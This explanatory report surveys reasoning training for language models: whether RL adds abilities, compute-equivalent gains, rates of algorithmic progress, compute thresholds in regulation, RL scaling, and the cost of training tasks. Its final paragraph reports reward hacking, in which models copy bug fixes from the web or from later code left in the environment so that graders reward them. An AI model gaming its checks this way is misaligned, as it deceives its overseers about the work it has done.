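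Fine-tuning the model only on its successful attempts, much as STaR does, worked faster at first but then stalled, because the model also copied invalid steps from attempts that happened to succeed. Reinforcement learning discouraged such steps when they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the conditions under which training adds ability. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems of the same length as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it used problems requiring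 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on much easier or harder problems didn't work as well.

Yue and colleagues may have found so little new ability because they tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining data covers heavily. If a base model can already solve most of a test's problems given enough attempts, reasoning training can add few new solutions on that test.

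Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data put the word problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to that setting when it made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. Adding a stage of mid-training on problems near the model's limit also helped, beating reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems for the same total compute.

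Models need some initial success because an all-or-nothing reward gives them nothing to learn from until they succeed. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for writing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to only 10%, and a model that never wrote it before training never learned to. When Qwen3-1.7B was given partial credit for getting close, it reached nearly 50%.

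Partial credit also raised the success rate on one AIME problem from 4% to 92%, compared with 10% when only the final answer earned credit. Clay and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. But they wrote the list of intermediate steps that earned credit, so some of the new knowledge came from them.

### What this means for sudden jumps

If reasoning training only selects among abilities the base model already has, developers can estimate the largest possible jump in advance by sampling the base model many times. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 10% of new competition problems in one attempt and 69% in 256 attempts, so training could raise its one-attempt score to about 69% at most. Such a jump could still be fast and cheap, as it was for R1-Zero, which trained for eight days. Progress would then slow until someone pretrained a better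 base model.

If training adds abilities, sampling the base model doesn't reliably show the limit of what training can achieve, and more reinforcement learning could keep producing unexpected abilities. The controlled studies point to something between adding and selecting, in which models learned to combine steps they already knew, on problems slightly beyond their reach. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing new training problems as a model improves, because problems that were once too hard become suitable. A series of small additions could then carry a model well past anything its base version could do. This doesn't happen automatically, though. After ProRL's long training, the problems its model could no longer solve outnumbered those it had newly learned to solve.

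### Once in a thousand tries

Reasoning training can matter a great deal in practice even if it only selects abilities the model already has. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 30 million tokens for one problem. Someone must then find the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. A program can do this for code with good tests, but majority voting usually fails when the right answer is so rare. Extra attempts don't help if a mistake can't be undone, as when a model sends a payment or deletes a file.

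Rare abilities are also easy to overlook. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries, a tester who tries it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step task about once in a thousand tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task about nine times in ten. If only the whole task is tested, the model will seem to have gained a new ability, even though it has learned no new steps.

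## The gains expressed as pretraining compute

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME. These figures can't be compared directly. A common scale is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a method has a CEG of 5 on some test, a model that uses it does as well as a model without it that had five times the pretraining compute.

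### From a score to an amount of compute

The calculation starts with models that share a design but differ in pretraining compute. Scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$S(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

S is the score as a fraction of 1, and C is the pretraining compute. At log₁₀ C = m the score is 50%, and k sets how steeply it rises with each tenfold increase in compute. To find the CEG, one takes the improved model's score S*, reads off the compute C′ at which the curve reaches that score, and divides by the compute C that the model actually used:

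$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\left[\ln\frac{S^*}{1-S^*} - \ln\frac{S}{1-S}\right]/k}$$

Suppose k, the increase in log-odds from ten times more pretraining compute, is 1.5, and a new training method raises a model's score from 50% to 80%. The log-odds rise from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 1.5 gives 0.924, and 10^0.924 is 8.4, so reaching 80% through pretraining alone would have taken about 8.4 times the compute.

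The result depends heavily on the slope. If k were 0.75, the same rise from 50% to 80% would count as a gain of about 70-fold. A very large CEG can therefore mean that a method is very good or that more pretraining barely helps on that test.

### Cheap improvements and what they are worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this use of the measure. It surveyed five kinds of improvement to a pretrained model: teaching it to use tools, writing better prompts, scaffolding (programs that organize many calls to the model), choosing among several candidate solutions, and making better data for fine-tuning.

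The estimates involved no new experiments. Most came from published results in which a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored higher on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did with an ordinary prompt. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one had used about nine times as much compute, and the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the prompt was at least about 9.

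The table gives some of their estimates. The last column compares the cost of an answer with and without the improvement.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, share of pretraining compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
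| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS (an agent that explores many possible actions) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Verification (a second model picks from 100 solutions) | over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text) | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
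| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed methods improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the pretraining compute. The gains were usually narrow, though. For example, Toolformer did not improve at translation even though it could call a translation system. More pretraining tends to help with almost everything, so a CEG of 20 on arithmetic is much less valuable than 20 times the pretraining.

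The InstructGPT figure is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Davidson and colleagues estimated it from OpenAI's measurements of how often people preferred each model's output. Supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 more than making the model 30 times larger would have, and RLHF added more than a further 130-fold increase in size would have. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. They call this estimate "overly optimistic" because RLHF had trained the model to produce what the raters liked. On most standard language tests, they found little or no gain.

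They also give a CEG of over 130 for three tests on which the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. Two are summarization tests. The third is TruthfulQA, where the figure is probably an artifact. In OpenAI's results, the small InstructGPT scored slightly below an untuned model of the same size, so fine-tuning can hardly explain why it beat GPT-3. Larger untuned models apparently did no better than small ones on this test, and if so, the score can't be meaningfully converted into an amount of pretraining.

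Similarly, the 3,900-fold figure mostly reflects how little a base model improves at following requests with more pretraining. It can't mean that InstructGPT was as capable as a GPT-3 trained with 3,900 times the compute.

The estimate of 0.31% of pretraining compute is also well below the 1.8% implied by OpenAI's own figures, apparently because it leaves out the pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning.

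### About ten times for reasoning models

In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute to get the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a CEG of about 9. Ho and Berg expected the reasoning models they studied to have used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

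They repeated the calculation with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and on two mathematics tests, one of them a mock AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Even for a single model, the estimate depended on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, had a CEG four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

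Epoch AI also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how much of the gain came from training. With thinking off, the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet should come from training alone, and any further improvement with thinking on should come from the extra test-time compute. The two contributions were about equal. Because CEGs multiply, an equal split of a total of 10 means roughly 3.2 from training and 3.2 from thinking.

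Epoch AI calls its own estimates "highly uncertain", with good reason:

- **The pairs are guesses.** OpenAI has not disclosed o1's base model, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may mean that more than reasoning training had changed.
- **There are few data points.** Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with known scores and compute to fit a curve, and Google's Gemini models had no compute estimates. Some of the test questions may also have leaked into training data.
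- **The curve mixes compute with other progress.** Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes the curve too steep. In the worked example above, a slope of 2 instead of 1.5 would lower the CEG from 8.4 to 4.9, so this error probably makes reasoning look less valuable than it was.
- **The result depends on how long the model thinks.** Versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to have larger CEGs.

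A different method gives some support for a large gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o1 at high effort scored 2.28. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without reasoning training that Epoch AI thinks used more training compute, scored 2.09. The extra pretraining evidently raised the score less than reasoning did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more compute GPT-4.5 used, so we can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from this comparison.

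### Where reasoning did not help

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. Reasoning training therefore helps on a much wider range of tasks than most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

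Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Both results fit the idea that reasoning training works best on mainly text-based tasks whose answers a program can check. But a program can easily check a location, and reasoning models did clearly better on another test that uses images. They also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Epoch AI thinks the idea is roughly right but says it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on any given test.

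The 10% figure doesn't carry over to work outside benchmarks. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with short, checkable answers because they are easy to grade, and reasoning training is best suited to those tasks. A sample of ordinary office work might contain a much larger share of tasks that gain nothing from it.

### Paying for thinking on every query

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that calling reasoning a cheap improvement in training leaves out most of its cost. A developer pays for pretraining once, but for a long chain of thought every time someone asks a question.

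An invented example shows how much the compute used to answer queries can matter. Suppose that pretraining a model takes 1 unit of compute and answering all the queries it ever receives takes another 1, for a total of 2. Reasoning training adds little to the pretraining compute, but thinking makes each answer use 15 times as much, so the total rises to 16. The developer could instead have pretrained a model with ten times the compute. Developers usually divide extra compute about evenly between a larger model and more data, so this model would have about 3.2 times the parameters and use 3.2 times as much compute per answer. Its total would be 10 + 3.2 = 13.2, compared with 16 for the reasoning model.

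If the two models are equally good, the one with more pretraining is cheaper overall. The answer changes with how much people use the model:

| Lifetime cost of answers without thinking | Total with thinking | Total with ten times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 76 | 26 |

Thinking takes less compute than extra pretraining when a model answers few questions, but more when hundreds of millions of users want it to think every time. In the middle row, thinking still takes less compute as long as users turn it on for fewer than 80% of queries.

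The multiplier of 15 is realistic. Epoch AI found that extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote by 10 to 20. Even with thinking off, that model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the increase over the older model was larger.

The even split between training and thinking is also doubtful, because some of the improvement that Epoch AI credited to training came from those extra tokens. Ord compared the two Claude models at equal output lengths and attributed between 63% and 92% of the gain in percentage points to longer output, depending on the test.

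Reasoning training still matters, because it makes a long chain of thought worth the extra compute. In DeepSeek's test, extra tokens barely helped GPT-4o, which had no such training. The contributions of the training and the extra tokens therefore depend on each other, so any division between them is partly arbitrary.

Ord's objection is strongest against the idea that a CEG of 10 saves a developer nine-tenths of the cost of a better model. It is weaker when the developer couldn't pretrain the better model anyway. Epoch AI notes that there may not be enough text to pretrain a leading model with many times today's compute, in which case longer reasoning may be the only way to get the better answer.

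### How much progress is that in a year?

Pretraining methods improve too, so the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. Published estimates of that yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and a tenfold gain is more impressive if the true figure is near the low end.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3.

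Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* led to a higher estimate of 6× a year, with intervals from 2× to 50× for different model families. Two other methods applied to the same question gave 10× and 20×.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models released from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of several capability levels. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment put the factor at about 60.

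The last column below shows how long each rate would take to produce a tenfold gain, the central estimate for reasoning.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | pretraining | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | mostly pretraining | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | pretraining and post-training | 10 months |
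| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | pretraining and post-training | 7 months |

By the first estimate, reasoning was worth about two years of ordinary improvement in pretraining. The MIRI rows can't be used in the same way because Scher's data already includes reasoning models, so the gain from reasoning is part of why his rates are so high.

The estimates also measure different things. Scher's measures how much compute a later developer needs to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached. The later developer can train on the stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the model it was distilled from, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps later developers much more than it helps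 the company trying to reach a new level first.

Scher's estimate also counts only training compute. One critic, in the discussion under Scher's full post, pointed out that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer, so the total compute needed to reach a given score has fallen more slowly than training compute has. Ord raises the same problem.

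Sparse data adds to these problems. Scher's trend lines often rest on five to eight models each, and the yearly rates range from 2 times at one capability level to about 30,000 times at another. He is cautious about his own headline figure and expects about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Anson Ho, who led both of the lower estimates, now guesses about 10 times a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

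Ho acknowledges that the method behind the original estimate of 3 times a year has its own weakness, because it treats every developer's methods as equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that if this is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach the same capability. It attributes a total gain of only 7.5 times to improvements shared across the field, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000 times.

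### Gains that depend on scale

A deeper problem is that a method's CEG may not be one fixed number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and Besiroglu's team had found for 2012 to 2023. They removed known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain individually. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, far less than the 21.7-fold product of their separate gains.

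The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In a comparison of models at different scales, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the Transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

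The only other improvement that grew with scale in this way was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of a total gain of 3,360 times (measured in logarithms, since the gains multiply), or a factor of about 2.1 per year. A developer still working with a small amount of compute would have gained only a factor of about 20 over the whole period.

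Much of the apparent steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from developers spending more compute on two old ones. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger Transformers with one added improvement that always halves the compute needed. The series' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two, with no yearly growth, when measured against Transformers without the improvement.

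The main weakness of this work is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend the trend across several orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the recent progress.

However, the gains from post-training also depend on scale, since chain-of-thought prompting and DeepSeek's reasoning training both failed on small models. On a small enough model, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning would be 1 or less, so Epoch AI's tenfold figure describes models around the size of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain may be higher or lower for models with far more pretraining.

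This makes it risky to add up post-training methods as though each had a fixed value. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an attempt to combine the methods introduced between 2020 and 2024, which gave a gain of roughly 10 times per year from post-training alone, but it advises readers to give the figure very little weight. Gundlach and colleagues' result for combined changes suggests that such a sum is more likely to be too high than too low.

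### Rules based on training compute

Some AI regulation uses training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Compute is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But a fixed threshold covers fewer of the most capable models as methods improve, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writes that gains from test-time compute further complicate the use of thresholds.

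The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has additional duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The total includes post-training, since the Act's recitals list fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data alongside pretraining. But every operation counts equally, regardless of how much it improves the model's abilities.

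A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays under the threshold if reasoning training adds 5%, which brings the total to 9.45 × 10²⁴. If the CEG is 10, the model then does as well on mathematics and science tests as one pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the threshold. The compute it uses to reason when it answers doesn't count toward the total. The Commission can still bring a model below the threshold under the stricter rules by designating it on other grounds.

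A second rule concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Repeating InstructGPT's post-training on a downloaded base model would use roughly 2%, and repeating DeepSeek-R1's would use roughly 5%. Both are far below the threshold, as is every method in Davidson and colleagues' survey for which they estimated training compute.

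In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer as a different way to deal with this. Developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, leaving room for what later post-training might add. The size of the buffer would depend on the expected CEG, and estimates for reasoning models range from 1 to 100.

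## How far reasoning training scales: o3, GPT-5 and ScaleRL

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training cost only about 5% as much as pretraining. When reasoning training is that small, a developer can make it ten times larger without needing many more chips. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes several times the entire previous compute budget. The table shows this for a model whose pretraining takes 100 units of compute.

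| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Growth of the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases together double the total, and the next two multiply it by 50.

Total training compute grows too, by about four times a year. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. After ten months it would use the entire budget, and could then grow only as fast as the budget. Starting at 0.1% would delay this by just five months.

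### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3, its next large reasoning model, four months after o1. A chart in the launch presentation plotted AIME scores against training compute, and showed the final o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts and didn't explain what the compute axis included. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) concludes that the axis almost certainly included only reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if pretraining were included.

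To guess how large o3's reasoning training was, Epoch AI looked at models with published details. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining, which now looks too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, based on DeepSeek's own figures. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%, but both were first trained on the outputs of other reasoning models, so their figures are weak evidence about o3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this stage but working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

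Epoch AI calculated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs by about 2026. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

xAI seems to have got there sooner. In *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), Ord points to a chart from the company's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests that the model's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

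### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform equally well, for $22 million instead of $202 million.

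Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good training tasks take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would presumably have produced a better model. The saving from using a smaller model applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

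The same analysis forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large to scale up without increasing total training compute. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* places it first on Epoch's capability index. No public estimate of its training compute appears to exist, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast. The other closed models of 2026 also lack reliable compute figures.

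### ScaleRL and the shape of the curve

Developers planning a large pretraining run can predict its result from smaller runs. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tried to make reinforcement learning equally predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the results fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

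R_C is the share of answers that are correct after training with compute C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula holds for one model and one set of training questions.

Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, both start at 20%. X has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. Y has a ceiling of 70%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 15,000 GPU-hours.

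| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| 10,000 | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 57.6% | 48.6% |
| 50,000 | 59.6% | 58.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.9% | 63.5% |

Anyone who compared them only at 10,000 hours would pick the wrong one for a large run. Fitting the curve to the early results can show which one has the higher ceiling before that run starts.

Khatri and colleagues used this approach to compare training choices on a model with 8 billion parameters. Several raised the ceiling:

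- **Model size.** A much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.
- **Longer answers.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result.
- **Larger batches.** These also started slower. Small batches stopped improving on outside tests such as AIME even while scores on questions like the training ones kept rising.
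- **The loss function.** GRPO and its close relatives ignore a token once its probability has moved too far. CISPO, an alternative, limits that token's weight but still learns from it.
- **Numerical precision.** The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

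Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. For instance, letting the model keep writing answers while its parameters are being updated wastes less chip time. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues had criticized in GRPO, made little difference.

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they removed one component at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even going back to the older loss function only lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore add little to a strong one.

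For the main test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. This is only a twofold extrapolation, and the test questions came from the same mathematics dataset as the training questions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of such predictions depends on the mixture of training data and the subject tested.

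Meta made a similar claim about a commercial model, Muse Spark, when it launched the model in April 2026, saying that its reinforcement learning delivered "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). Meta published curves in which pass@1 and pass@16 rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Those curves measure performance on the training data, so they are better evidence of stable training than of growing general ability.

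### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Gains from reinforcement learning can be predictable and still expensive. Ord compared the two charts from the o1 launch, each covering about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, longer thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in thinking and 16.5 for each tenfold increase in training. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 3.6 tenfold increases, which Ord rounds to four, or 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

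He then converted the figure into an equivalent amount of pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times the test-time compute helps about as much as using 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as test-time scaling does for the same gain, a step of that size would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

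This mattered little while reinforcement learning was cheap. Ord supposed that going from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Getting the same improvement from longer thinking would have meant tripling the tokens in every answer. He estimated that by October 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. The next millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. He thought that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

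Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the evidence for Ord's factor of 10,000 is weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, reducing the factor from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

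Part of the poor return may come from answers getting longer during training. In the comments on the forum version of *How well does RL scale*, Ord notes that the length of R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows at the same rate, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Limiting answer length would reduce the problem. The commenter who raised the point guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, far less than Ord's million.

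Another commenter objected that more thinking eventually stops helping any given model, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. The commenter argued that no amount of thinking would make GPT-4 as good as GPT-5. Ord largely accepted this, but said users must still pay for the longer chains of thought that the training makes worthwhile. He doubted that consumers who pay about $1 a day for AI could pay much more than $10.

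Epoch AI expects that burden to shrink, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. But Ord's argument is mostly about the cost of the best performance available at the time, which can stay high even as earlier levels of performance get cheaper.

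The factor of a million is the weakest part of Ord's case, since it combines two rough ratios and extends them far beyond the data. His argument about the budget is much stronger because it holds whatever the true slope is. A tenfold increase in reasoning training once added 9% to the total training budget, but now it makes that budget several times larger.

### Tasks, graders and long attempts

Reasoning training can run short of practice problems as well as compute. For anything beyond mathematics, the model usually also needs an environment in which it can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a website. Each task also includes an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them for an article that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

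Their interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on compute for each task, so a bad $200 task can waste twelve times its price in compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence*, the three biggest data suppliers each have annual revenue of over $1 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, but that is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI alone was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. The interviewees found it much harder to manage a growing workforce of task writers and check their work than to pay for the tasks.

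Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model, since GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches around 70%. As a model improves, more tasks become too easy to train on, so training needs a continuing supply of harder ones.

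The token limit also affects difficulty. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, divide the limit by the average number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. Successes are too rare to learn from when this ratio is far below 1, and each round of training adds little when it is very high. In their experiments, training worked best at a ratio of 1.5 to 2, so a problem that takes 10,000 tokens on average calls for a limit of 15,000 to 20,000.

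Training on longer tasks requires more tokens for each success the model can learn from. Sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem, at 10,000 tokens each, come to 160,000 tokens. If a software project takes a million tokens per attempt and the model succeeds once in 64 attempts, it has to generate 64 million tokens for a single success, 400 times as many. A single score at the end also doesn't identify which of the many steps were good.

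Barber and Denain's interviewees raised reward hacking more consistently than any other quality problem. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code left in the environment. The grader then rewards the copied fix, and training makes this behavior more common. Models had improved in this respect over the previous year, but designers still needed many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

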